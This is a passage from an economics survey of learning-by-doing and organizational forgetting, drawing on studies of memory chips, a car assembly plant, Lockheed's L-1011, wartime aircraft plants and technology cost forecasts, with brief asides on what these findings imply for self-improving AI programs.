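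The average falls only to 18%, which Irwin and Klenow take as broad support for their results. But the figures for the three newest chips are too unstable to show how fast firms learned to make any one of them. The estimates of learning from rivals are also sensitive to the assumed elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.4 instead of 1.8, a firm learns about a fifth as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, and Siebert's elasticity of about 1 would presumably lower the figure further. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also uses quarterly data on memory chip makers, finds less learning when it allows for firms that make several kinds of chip.

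### Defects on an assembly line

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a major carmaker's assembly plant just after the company had redesigned the car, rearranged the line and organized the workers into teams. They did not have to infer performance from prices, because software recorded problems at several hundred operations on each of about 190,000 cars, sometimes taking the data directly from the tools. The equipment stayed essentially the same all year, so new capital cannot explain the gains, though it might explain those at the Calship yard.

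The paper counts defects instead of costs because the speed of the line, which largely determines unit cost, often depended on demand and holidays. The average car had about 70 defects in mid-August, when production began, and about 20 eight weeks later, a fall of roughly 70%. The paper's introduction gives the fall as more than 80%, but its detailed results support the lower figure. Defects then took the rest of the production year to halve to about 10 per car.

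A single power law with a learning rate of 18 to 19% fits both the fast early drop in defects and the slower later one. At that rate, defects halve with each tenfold increase in experience. Experience grew a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, enough to halve defects twice, and then took many months to grow another tenfold.

Adding a time trend did not weaken the result, unlike in Nordhaus's industry data. The exponent on experience rose from about 0.3 to between 0.33 and 0.36. Time itself was associated with slightly more defects, possibly because of forgetting. Experience and time are easier to separate here because experience grew so unevenly over the year.

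Levitt and colleagues used the carmaker's own quality audits to check whether workers had simply stopped reporting defects as the year went on. In these audits, inspectors examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day and scored every fault by its seriousness. The average score also fell by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks. Each additional defect on a car was associated with about 48 cents more in warranty payments during its first months on the road.

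The close fit does not prove that making cars caused the improvement. Levitt and colleagues point out that a plant may deliberately run slowly at first to give staff time to solve problems, then speed up once they have. The problem-solving would then raise both output and quality, and cumulative output would increase at the same time without causing the improvement.

### Volume and deliberate effort

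Evidence from chip plants supports that explanation. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that the learning curve results from deliberate work to raise yield rather than as an incidental by-product of volume. An earlier version of their analysis, which Appleyard and colleagues summarize, measured defects per square centimetre of wafer. New processes improved faster when plants assigned more engineers to experiments and to organized problem-solving, particularly on steps that fell outside their physical tolerances.

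In such an experiment, engineers might change one step for some wafers and compare their yield with that of the others. Random variation in yield can hide a real improvement or create the appearance of one. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, estimated this variation from detailed yield data at five plants and argued that a plant with less of it may learn more effectively. By the usual statistical rule, a plant with half the variation needs only a quarter as many wafers to detect a given improvement, so two plants with the same output could learn at very different speeds.

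The car plant had a simpler system. Each team had a whiteboard where workers noted problems with the process, and managers came by about every two weeks to fix what they could at reasonable cost. In the audits, the most serious faults also declined fastest, which suggests that the staff chose which problems to work on. Levitt and colleagues conclude that experience gave managers an opportunity to improve the plant, but that managers had to act on it.

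*What's Experience Got to Do with It?* (Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, 2000), a study of specialty chemicals, traces most of the differences in learning rates between products to process research. Such research can produce an apparent learning curve. Suppose a company sells 1,000 tonnes a year of one chemical and 100 tonnes of another, and a $500 research project would save $1 per tonne of either. The project pays for itself in six months on the larger product but takes five years on the smaller one. A company that wants its money back within a year will keep improving only the larger product. That product will have both more cumulative output and lower costs, even if nobody learned anything by making it.

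Some discoveries may still require production. Most makers of standard chips first try out a new process in a separate development plant, but such plants cannot fully reproduce the volumes of a large memory chip factory. Appleyard and colleagues give this as one reason some memory chip makers move new processes into their factories before they fully understand them. Von Hippel and Tyre similarly found that engineers discovered many problems only by using new machines. The chip and car studies are therefore compatible with a limited form of learning by doing, in which production reveals problems and someone then has to spend time and money solving them. Wright's law leaves out that second step, and its exponent could change if a firm hired more engineers or paid less attention to its whiteboards.

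### Workers, equipment and routines

Seven weeks after the car plant's first shift began building the redesigned model, the plant added a second shift. The new workers had spent one week watching the first shift at the stations they would take over. They had slightly fewer defects than the first shift from the beginning, and over the year they averaged 5 to 10% fewer. If most of the plant's know-how had been in the first shift's skills, the new workers should have started with many more defects.

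Because the second shift started at such a low level, it had little left to gain at first. Its learning curve is much flatter, with a learning rate of about 10% in the weekly data and almost zero in the daily data. The shift benefited from improvements that others had already made, so an analyst with records only from that shift would have wrongly concluded that the plant barely learned.

Levitt and colleagues also found that the same stations tended to cause trouble on both shifts. Of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift in a given week, nearly two thirds were also in the worst fifth on the second. This is weaker evidence about where the plant kept its knowledge, because a bad batch of parts would also affect both shifts.

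A third source of evidence is absences, which rose over the year while defects fell. Days with more absences had more defects, but defects would have been only about 1% lower if absences had stayed at the level of the plant's better-attended periods. Levitt and colleagues infer that most of the know-how was in the equipment or the organization rather than in individual workers. However, team members rotated through their team's tasks and covered for each other, so a few absences would do little harm even if all the knowledge were in workers' heads. The start of the second shift is better evidence because it put a whole new workforce on the line.

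It is still unclear whether the knowledge was in adjusted tools, redesigned tasks or managers' routines. Chip makers' experience suggests that some of it is tied to specific equipment and surroundings. Hatch and Mowery found that part of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only where they developed it, so a firm effectively loses that part when it moves the process to a factory. The loss was smaller when the two sites had the same equipment and were close together. Several companies that Appleyard and colleagues studied required the receiving factory to have an identical set of machines.

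Sharing knowledge between sites takes work as well. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who said the company's plants in Burlington, Vermont, and Sindelfingen, Germany, regularly compared the causes of faults in the same memory chip. The engineers attributed higher yields at both plants to these exchanges and to hard work on both sides.

### The next product

A firm's know-how helps less when the product changes. Irwin and Klenow tested whether experience with one generation of memory chips lowered the cost of the next. Earlier experience made a meaningful difference in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. For the 64K chip the estimate was fairly large but too imprecise to rely on, and for the 4M and 16M chips it was zero. Newcomers could also compete, and seven firms entered the market for 64K chips without experience of the previous generation, while five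 firms left.

Experience with an older product may help in ways that cost estimates miss. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing*, found that chip makers with experience in one generation of process technology were more likely to adopt the next, but found no such effect for still older technologies. However, their result is about the decision to adopt, and firms that had invested in the previous generation may have been more committed to the business anyway.

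How much learning carries over probably depends on how much of the process stays the same. According to Appleyard and colleagues, memory chip makers solve most of the critical problems with the first design in a new generation, and later, smaller versions of the same chip cause fewer problems. New processes also take longer to develop when a larger share of their steps is new.

Lafond and colleagues report an exponent of 0.68 for memory chips over several decades, about twice the typical exponent within one chip generation. If little production know-how passes from one generation to the next, much of the steeper long-run decline probably came from new designs and processes.

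The car plant introduced two more variants of its model during the year, both on the same basic platform as the first. The second variant started with far more defects than the first had at that point, though fewer than the first had started with, and fell to the first's level after four weeks. The third variant never caught up, and in the last 12 weeks of the year it averaged about 16 defects per car, compared with about 8 for each of the others. Workers who already knew the plant, the teams and a closely related car therefore still had much to learn when a new variant arrived, whereas new workers on an existing car had very little to learn.

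Introducing new products also set back work on old ones. While the plant was building up production of the third variant, defects on the first rose by almost 30%, after allowing for experience. The third was a specialized version of the first, and Levitt and colleagues suggest that its problems drew staff away from the variant most like it. Hatch and Mowery found the same pattern in chip plants, where debugging a new process took scarce engineers away from improving existing ones. A firm that introduces products quickly may therefore learn less about each of them.

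Neither industry offers clear evidence that firms became better at learning itself, the kind of improvement recursive self-improvement would require. Irwin and Klenow's learning rates average 22% for the four oldest chips in the table and 18% for the four newest. In the car plant, the learning rate was about 21% for the first variant but only 12 to 15% for the later two, even though staff had by then spent months finding and fixing problems. These comparisons are rough because newer chips were harder to make, so engineers may have become more skilled without achieving faster gains, and the later car variants may have had fewer avoidable defects to remove. A better test would compare the engineer-hours needed to solve similarly difficult problems at different dates.

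## How organizations forget what they have learned

The car plant kept most of its know-how when a new shift joined the line, but other organizations seem to lose theirs. At the California factories where Lockheed built its L-1011 airliner, labour per aircraft began to rise in the 1970s, after the company had built more than a hundred. Economists call the loss of production know-how over time organizational forgetting. Wright's law cannot account for it because the law depends only on cumulative output, which never falls.

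### Experience that depreciates

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, introduced what became the usual way to model forgetting, which is to treat know-how like a machine that wears out. Let K be retained experience, q the output of one month and δ the share of K that survives each month. Then

K(t+1) = δ × K(t) + q

If δ is 1, K is ordinary cumulative output. If δ is below 1, recent production counts for more than old production. Wright's law can still hold exactly, with K in place of E:

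cost = a × K^(−b)

A factory with constant output adds q to its stock every month and loses (1 − δ) × K. The loss grows with the stock until it equals the addition, and K stops growing at

K = q/(1 − δ)

If a factory retains 96% of its accumulated experience each month, that experience can't exceed 25 months' output. The table shows a factory with a learning rate of 20% and cost set to 100 after the first month.

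| Months of production | Retained experience, in months of output | Cost with forgetting | Cost without forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 9.7 | 48 | 45 |
| 24 | 15.6 | 41 | 36 |
| 60 | 22.8 | 37 | 27 |
| 120 | 24.8 | 36 | 21 |
| 240 | 25.0 | 35 | 17 |

After five years the factory is close to a plateau. Another doubling of retained experience would still cut its cost by 20%, but the factory can't reach that at its current rate of output. Doubling monthly output would double the ceiling on retained experience and eventually cut cost by 20%, while halving output would eventually raise cost by 25%. In either case, retained experience would take about 17 months to move halfway to its new level.

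The ceiling depends heavily on the retention rate. Costs in the next table are on the same scale as in the last one.

| Monthly retention | Share left after a year | Ceiling, in months of output | Cost at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 4 | 64 |
| 0.90 | 28% | 10 | 48 |
| 0.96 | 61% | 25 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 100 | 23 |

Forgetting also makes learning harder to distinguish from economies of scale. In the earlier example, two factories each make 1,000 engines a month, but one has done so for ten years and the other for one. With a learning rate of 20% and no forgetting, the older factory's costs would be 52% lower than the newer one's. With retention of 0.96, they would be only 26% lower, and after another ten years the two factories would have almost the same costs. From then on, their costs would depend on how fast they produce, as with economies of scale.

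If output grows exponentially, retained experience has no ceiling and eventually grows at the same rate as output. Cost then falls by the same percentage each year as it would without forgetting, but from a higher level. With output growing by 30% a year and monthly retention of 0.96, cost would be more than a third higher at every date than without forgetting. The steady price declines of solar panels and memory chips are therefore compatible with substantial forgetting, and are little help in estimating how much occurred.

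The feedback between cost and demand removes the ceiling on K only if it is strong. Sales rise in proportion to K^(bε), while monthly losses rise in proportion to K. If the feedback strength bε is below 1, losses eventually catch up with additions and K stops growing. If it is above 1, K can grow without limit, but only if it starts high enough; otherwise losses exceed additions and K shrinks. For a program that learns from its own games on fixed computing power, the feedback strength is b. At ordinary industrial learning rates b is below 1, so this kind of forgetting would eventually stop the program's improvement.

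### Shipyards and pizza stores

Argote and colleagues fitted the equation to data from the wartime Liberty shipyards, estimating δ rather than assuming it is 1. They concluded that know-how depreciates rapidly and that cumulative output "significantly overstates the persistence of learning". The cause was unclear, because hiring and firing made no significant difference in their analysis.

Thompson re-examined the case in 2007 with records from the National Archives and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none. He used the records to control for the mix of ships each yard was building. A yard that turned to other vessels would have delivered fewer Liberty ships, and might have needed more labour for each while its staff divided their attention. An analyst who saw only Liberty ships could easily mistake this for forgetting.

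Thompson also tried other forms of the learning curve, which is a useful check because a curve that flattens for reasons other than forgetting can produce an estimate of δ below 1. In the example above, a factory with constant output and retention of 0.96 has nearly the same cost history as one that has reached a technical limit. Since Thompson's records are more detailed and cover the same shipbuilding programme, the Liberty yards are no longer good evidence of rapid forgetting.

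The other early estimate comes from pizza stores, which make a much simpler product. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) followed 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. Ten franchisees of the same corporation owned the stores. Weekly data showed that unit cost fell significantly as the stores gained experience, but that the know-how behind the savings depreciated rapidly.

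Product changes are presumably a smaller problem in pizza stores than in shipyards. But a year and a half covers barely more than one cycle of seasons, so it is hard to separate forgetting from ordinary slow periods. The result also may not apply to manufacturers with little staff turnover and a lot of equipment. However, there is some evidence of forgetting beyond labour-intensive work. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examines 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a carmaker and reports that forgetting affected the gains in quality.

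### Lockheed's L-1011

Forgetting is hard to detect when a factory produces at a steady rate, as most military contractors do. Benkard notes in *Learning and Forgetting* that a learning rate of 20% without forgetting and a rate of 25% with some forgetting might fit their records equally well. Lockheed's L-1011 airliner is a better test because its yearly output varied between 4 and 42. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, a volatile period for airlines, and Benkard obtained the hours of direct labour for almost every aircraft.

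The 112th aircraft took 226,000 labor hours, about one sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose, reaching a late peak at the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. An ordinary learning curve with a learning rate of 30% fits the first 112 aircraft well, but an ordinary curve leaves about 45% of the variation in hours unexplained across the 238 aircraft with complete data. When Benkard let experience depreciate in the model, the unexplained share fell to about 9%.

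Benkard also allowed for a change in the product. In 1978 Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. He modelled experience with the older models and with the -500 as separate stocks, and estimated that about 70% of the experience from building one type carried over to the other. As a result, the first -500 needed about 25% more labour than an older model would have needed at the time. If Lockheed had then built equal numbers of both, each aircraft would have taken about 11% more labour than if it had built only one type.

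With this allowance, Benkard estimates monthly retention at 0.96, so 61% of experience remains after a year. Without it, the estimate is 0.952, because some of the extra labour due to the new model is mistaken for forgetting. Other versions of the analysis give values as low as 0.946, or 51% a year. Benkard points out that all of these are much higher than the earlier estimates for shipyards and pizza stores.

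Benkard's learning rate of 35 to 40% is the saving from doubling retained experience, which is harder than doubling cumulative output. With an exponent of about 0.63, halving annual output would eventually raise labour per aircraft by about 55%. Faster production would have helped Lockheed for the same reason. Benkard calculates that building a single model at 40 a year instead of 20 would have lowered average hours per aircraft by 13%, for the same total number of aircraft.

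He attributes the forgetting mainly to what happens to workers. Aircraft assembly is labour-intensive, and a single assembly can take as long as four weeks, so workers may repeat a task only rarely. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and companies often cannot rehire the same people later. Its union contract added to the disruption by letting senior workers move into better jobs that became vacant and displace junior colleagues during lay-offs. As a result, one vacancy could put as many as ten people in unfamiliar positions.

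### Other reasons for rising costs

Costs can also rise after a slump without any loss of know-how. A company that keeps idle workers on its payroll records more hours per unit, and the hours spent on fixed tasks such as supervision are spread over fewer units. These effects should be largest when output is lowest and disappear when orders return. At Lockheed, however, hours per unit peaked when output was near its second high. Benkard also tested whether the rate of output, or changes in it, could explain the rise in hours. Neither made much difference once he allowed for forgetting.

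Another difficulty is that high labour hours may cause low output, because a company that has trouble building an aircraft may slow production or raise the aircraft's price. To avoid this problem, Benkard relied on changes in output associated with outside conditions, such as world GDP and oil prices.

A new model, the -500, is a more serious alternative explanation. One of Benkard's regressions leaves out forgetting and uses ordinary cumulative output, the rate of production and a single permanent increase in hours when the -500 was introduced. It leaves only about 7% of the variation unexplained, the same as his preferred regression. He rejects it because the -500 took more and more labour for about two years after its introduction, although Lockheed added no further models. A one-time increase cannot produce that pattern, but causes other than forgetting can.

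Shortages of parts are another possible explanation. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed production costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. The study's cost model includes strikes, shortages of parts and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance, since airlines with grounded aircraft may demand parts from unfinished ones. These factors closely tracked the cost of the company's MD-80 airliner, including a period when costs rose as the factory increased output to meet new orders. Labour hours at Lockheed peaked at the same stage of the cycle.

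Kleiner and colleagues then applied the model to the L-1011 and found a much smaller role for forgetting than Benkard had. They had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used another variable as a substitute. If that variable rose and fell with output, it could have absorbed some of the effect of forgetting. Their result is a good reason to treat 0.96 as a low estimate of retention at Lockheed, but it doesn't establish that retention was complete.

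They also compared costs before and after strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, which they interpret as workers getting out of practice while managers preserved the organization's know-how. This is weak evidence against Benkard's findings. Even if a strike stopped production entirely for three months, his estimates imply that hours would rise by only about 8%. Strikers also usually return to their old jobs, so costs after a strike don't show what happens when a company lays people off and later trains others.

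The same arithmetic suggests that forgetting does not explain most of the 39% rise in hours at the end of the B-17 programme. At Benkard's rate of retention, even four months without any production would have raised hours by only about a tenth. The plant's conversion to the B-29 is a more likely explanation.

### People who leave and people out of practice

Company records of output and labour cannot show whether know-how disappears because people leave or because those who stay get out of practice. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates these two causes using records of individual paramedics' ambulance responses to injuries in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. It allows the share of experience that a company retains to differ between people who stay and people who leave. Studies such as Benkard's have to assume that the shares are equal.

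David and Brachet found that turnover has about twice the effect of skill decay on organizational forgetting. Suppose, for illustration, that a company retains 90% of a worker's past experience from one period to the next if the worker stays, but 70% if the worker leaves. When a worker leaves, the company loses 30% of that experience. It would have lost 10% anyway through lack of practice, so the departure caused the other 20%.

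Ambulance companies may lose more know-how through turnover than most employers. Dispatchers have to send whichever crew is close and available, which limits how well a company can match staff to tasks, and stressful work and low pay make paramedics hard to keep. In the car plant, by contrast, little of the know-how seems to have depended on particular workers. David and Brachet argue that failing to record experience worsens the losses from both turnover and individual forgetting, since new workers have nothing to consult and existing ones cannot refresh their memories.

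Skill decay is easiest to see when someone stops doing a job and later resumes it. Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026), in *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, studied US military doctors who returned from deployments. In the first two months after a surgeon's return, the patient readmission rate rose by 48%, then returned to normal within six months. Obstetricians performed more caesarean sections for up to nine months after returning, which Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret as a change in clinical judgement. Staff turnover cannot explain either result. But both concern individuals, and a hospital with several surgeons could presumably reduce the harm by reassigning patients.

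Knowledge stored in files or model weights would not decay through disuse or leave with a departing employee, since its owner can keep a copy. Layoffs could still remove the people who know how to use it. Changes of product would also remain a problem, because stored knowledge may fit a new task poorly. Unit costs would rise whenever the owner had to pay for underused computers, even if no knowledge were lost.

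## Tests across many technologies and in wartime

Most of the evidence so far comes from one plant, firm or industry at a time, where experience usually grew along with calendar time, investment and the rate of output. With larger datasets, researchers can test whether experience or time forecasts cost better, and study periods when output rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost.

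### Forecasting from past dates

To test a law by hindcasting, a researcher picks a past date, fits the law using only earlier data, and compares its forecasts with what happened next. This is a harder test than checking how well the law fits data already used to build it, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any past record.

Nagy and colleagues hindcast the costs of their 62 technologies, using yearly records that ran for 10 to 39 years. They started with six formulas:

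- Wright's law, in which cost depends on experience
- Wright's law with experience lagged by a year
- a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year
- Goddard's law, in which cost depends only on yearly output, as it would if economies of scale explained everything
- a combination of Wright's and Moore's laws, from Nordhaus
- a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen

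Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but only narrowly. Moore's law did slightly worse at long range, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law did significantly worse at short range, which suggests that past production matters in addition to scale. But its forecasts were only a little less accurate, and Nagy and colleagues concluded that economies of scale are also important.

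The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was dropped from the final comparison. This is a practical result of the problem Nordhaus described, since the split between experience and time that a regression happens to produce may be useless a few years later.

Forecast error differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the most predictable technologies. For electricity from home solar panels, the predicted cost in 2020, based on data up to 2009, was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

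Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for 51 technologies, forecasting up to 20 years ahead from only six years of data at a time. Wright's law again did slightly better than Moore's. When the forecast from one law was too high, the forecast from the other usually was too, by a similar amount. The test favored Wright's law, because its forecasts used the true future experience, which a real forecaster would have to guess. An earlier test by Alberth, which Lafond and colleagues cite, found that experience predicted costs far better than time did. However, Alberth forecast a number of doublings of experience ahead rather than a number of years, so the results are hard to compare.

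Lafond and colleagues also calculated how large the errors ought to be. Suppose that cost follows Moore's law, apart from random yearly changes with a standard deviation of s, and that a forecaster estimates the trend from n yearly changes. For a forecast t years ahead, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is

variance = s² × (t + t²/n)

The first term, t, comes from new random changes that pile up after the forecast. The second, t²/n, comes from error in the estimated trend, which does more damage the further the forecaster extends it. For solar panels s is about 15%. With five yearly changes to go on, a forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3 after ten years and 4.6 after twenty. With 40 yearly changes, the factor after twenty years is about 2.3. (These figures ignore the tendency of one year's random change to affect the next, which makes errors somewhat larger.)

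If experience grows at a constant rate, Wright's law gives the same formula as Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Lafond and colleagues observed forecast errors about as large as their theory predicted, so forecasters can attach realistic error bands to a learning curve. But the researchers note that they did not test whether a spurious relation between experience and cost would have done equally well.

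### Smooth growth and its exceptions

Sahal's identity means that the two laws give the same forecast whenever experience grows exponentially. They can differ only to the extent that growth is uneven, and for most products it was very even. Makers' experience with vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, grew by 13.7% a year with a standard deviation of just 0.8 percentage points. Over ten years, variation that small would typically change a Wright's law forecast by less than 2%. Random changes would move the cost itself by about 16%, so even careful statistics could not identify the better law from such a record.

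Products with erratic growth should be more informative. The table lists the six products in Lafond and colleagues' data whose experience grew most unevenly relative to its average growth. The last two columns show the standard deviation of the yearly change in cost that each law leaves unexplained.

| Product | Average growth of experience per year | Standard deviation of that growth | Unexplained by Moore's law | Unexplained by Wright's law |
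|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary magnesium | 16% | 21% | 8.9% | 8.8% |
| Wind turbines | 36% | 34% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Titanium sponge | 24% | 20% | 9.9% | 7.5% |
| Laser diodes | 82% | 63% | 20.2% | 22.7% |
| Black-and-white televisions | 13% | 9% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Polystyrene | 21% | 15% | 8.6% | 9.7% |

Moore's law fits slightly better for four of the six products, although the largest proportional difference, for titanium sponge, favours Wright's law. If experience were the main cause of falling costs, one would expect Wright's law to fit clearly better. But six products are too few to settle the matter, and errors in the production figures would worsen the fit of Wright's law without affecting that of Moore's.

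Both studies largely lack the most informative cases, because the two laws disagree most about products with constant output. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves, kept only products that had clearly improved, and left out electric ranges because their output had not grown. Nagy and colleagues similarly report that yearly output rarely fell much in their data.

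Magee and colleagues found fields in which costs fell exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that these fields break the experience curve, because a fixed exponent cannot turn uneven growth in experience into a steady fall in cost. But Magee and colleagues measured experience by yearly patents, which count inventions rather than units produced, and a field can make many more units without patenting more. These cases are therefore better evidence against a law based on accumulated inventive effort than against one based on production.

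Forecasting tests support the claim that costs fall fairly regularly, but they give little reason to think that producing more would make costs fall faster. To test this, researchers need cases where output changed for some reason other than a change in cost.

### American war production

The Second World War came close to providing such a test. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, argue that the armed forces ordered what they needed to win, whatever it cost. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which coordinated American war industry, listed three criteria for placing contracts, and price was not among them. Fast delivery came first, followed by saving the best facilities for the most difficult products and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. Orders also rose steeply and later fell, so experience did not simply increase in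 step with time.

Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why this helps. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 cars a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour per car kept falling even after output dropped, and its relation to experience was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. If high output had kept costs down, labour per car should have risen when output dropped, as labour per unit did at the end of the B-17 and Liberty ship programmes.

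The study draws on three sets of data:

- monthly labour hours for 152 products or plants, of which 124 were combinations of an aircraft and a plant, 23 were Ford products and 5 were types of ship
- an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives
- monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department

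For each product, Lafond and colleagues estimated the equation

change in log(cost) = −h − b × change in log(E)

where h, as in Nordhaus's model, is the rate at which cost falls with time alone. Even when price has no effect on demand, a regression on experience alone would credit experience with the effect of time, so the equation needs both terms. It can separate them only if experience grows faster in some months than in others. Experience and time still rose together to a considerable degree, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.86, but the correlations in an earlier study of the chemical industry were all above 0.9.

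The table converts the main estimates into learning rates and yearly percentages.

| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Learning rate | Yearly fall from time alone | Share of fall due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 14% | 23% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 5% | 46% | 54% |

Without the term for time, the learning rate would be 16% instead of 14% for labour hours, and 7% instead of 4% for unit costs. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

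Labour hours fell much faster than costs, partly because aircraft dominate the labour data and partly, perhaps, because plants were adding equipment. The learning rates for costs and prices are far below the 20% that writers on learning curves usually quote, and they are more relevant to how much cheaper a whole product becomes with experience. If only about half of a typical decline comes from experience, an industry's price history overstates how much the industry improved through its own experience.

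### How firm the wartime shares are

The equal split is less certain than it looks in the table. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) re-estimated the results under other assumptions in *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”*.

The contract prices are the weakest of the three. They cover only seven branches, after the researchers left out the Quartermaster Corps, which bought common goods such as clothing at prices that rose during the war. In the main regression, neither experience nor time has a statistically significant effect. When the regression allows each branch its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience disappears, though the margin of error is wide.

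The labour results are more robust. Letting every product have its own time trend barely changes the estimate. But when the regression uses the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, the exponent falls by half, from 0.22 to 0.11, and time accounts for about 55% of the decline. Allowing for forgetting also raises the share of the decline attributed to time, from 33% to 46%. In the best fit, makers retain 91% of their experience each month, or only about a third after a year. Allowing for forgetting hardly improves the fit, though, so this is weak evidence that makers forgot this quickly.

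Another uncertainty is how much experience makers had before the war. They had built about 60,000 planes before it and built some 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that every aircraft model began with experience equal to about a fifth of its wartime output. For trucks, they assumed prior experience equal to twice the wartime output. An error of a factor of two in either direction would not change the conclusion much, but if all their guesses for the contract data were twenty times too high, time would explain the whole fall in prices.

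"Time" in these regressions is a proxy for everything that lowered costs regardless of how many units of a product its makers had built, including general advances in manufacturing and perhaps lessons from other plants. "Experience" likewise includes anything that grew with a product's output, such as research or new machinery. The study had no measure of research or new machinery for individual products, so it does not resolve Thompson's objection that investment accounts for much of what looked like learning at the Liberty yards.

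The wartime design largely rules out the possibility that products sold in greater numbers because they had become cheap. It rules this out less completely for individual plants, because the military could still send more orders to a plant that was getting better at its work, even if its total demand for bombers did not depend on their price.

### Plants under pressure

In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) assembled monthly records for 61 American aircraft plants making 83 models, a total of 204 production lines. Lines that accumulated more experience had already been more productive than others in the year before. Afterwards, if anything, they lost some of their lead. An analyst fitting an ordinary learning curve would have attributed this earlier advantage to experience.

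To avoid the problem, he looked for changes in orders that had nothing to do with the plant receiving them. He divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. For each production line, he predicted demand from the output of every other line making the same type. The military might choose between two bomber plants according to which was more efficient, but the choice between bombers and fighters depended mainly on strategy. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, Germany, beyond the range of fighter escorts. The losses strengthened the case for buying fighters as escorts, regardless of how productive the fighter plants were.

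Ilzetzki found that when demand for a production line's aircraft rose by 1% relative to other lines, output per hour of labour rose by about a third of a percent within a year. Productivity rose by a similar amount when he counted capital as well as labour, measuring capital by the floor space in use. Allowing for investment in equipment and for extra shifts made little difference. These checks on the role of capital are an advantage over the study of all military goods, where they were not possible.

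The gains were much larger at plants that were already near capacity. Ilzetzki measured capacity use by dividing a plant's actual hours of work by the hours it would have logged if it had run its busiest shift around the clock. At the median plant, this figure peaked at 52% in late 1942, up from about 35% in peacetime. For the same increase in demand, plants that began the war above the median gained 60% more in output per hour than the others, and about twice as much when he counted capital too. Plants with long working weeks or in places with a shortage of workers also gained more. He calls this pattern learning by necessity.

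Ilzetzki suggests that a plant with idle machines can meet new orders by running them longer, whereas a plant already stretched has to find a better way of working. Records show that stretched plants moved about a tenth of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a surge in demand, while plants with spare capacity did not. Stretched plants also contained absenteeism better. They seem to have been quicker to replace near-handmade construction with assembly lines, though Ilzetzki describes the evidence for this as suggestive. Car makers had used assembly lines for decades, so aircraft makers could adopt them without having to discover anything by building aircraft.

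A plant's initial use of capacity was not random, so something else about busy plants could explain their response to extra demand. Busy plants were older on average, but the difference in response between busy and less busy plants became slightly larger when Ilzetzki allowed for age. Over the war as a whole, the less busy plants improved at least as much as the busy ones, which improved more only in response to extra demand, so a generally faster rate of improvement doesn't explain the difference either.

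### Past output or present orders

The two wartime studies disagree about which measure of output matters. Lafond and colleagues find that current output has almost no effect on cost once they allow for experience and time. Ilzetzki finds that experience has only a very brief effect on productivity once he allows for current output.

The disagreement matters because of the size of his estimate. If the same relation held for large changes, doubling the rate of orders would raise output per hour by about 26% and so cut labour per aircraft by about 21%. That is almost exactly Wright's learning rate, which is the reduction from doubling cumulative output. In a plant whose rate of output and experience grew together, an analyst could easily mistake one effect for the other.

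Ilzetzki does not claim to have refuted learning by doing, and he notes that his results could also reflect learning with substantial forgetting. His method predicts current orders better than it predicts experience, and it removes the effect of the previous six months' output, which leaves little recent experience to measure. His comparisons between plants would also miss any learning that plants gained from one another. Lafond and colleagues did not correct for how the military chose among plants, which could make experience look more important than it was. However, it is hard to explain by pressure alone why labour hours for the Ford armoured car kept falling after orders dropped.

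The studies agree that a surge in outside demand made production more efficient. If Ilzetzki's explanation is right, the improvement depended on managers having a pressing reason to look for it, and a plant that made as many units without that pressure would have improved less.

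## Where industrial learning curves flatten

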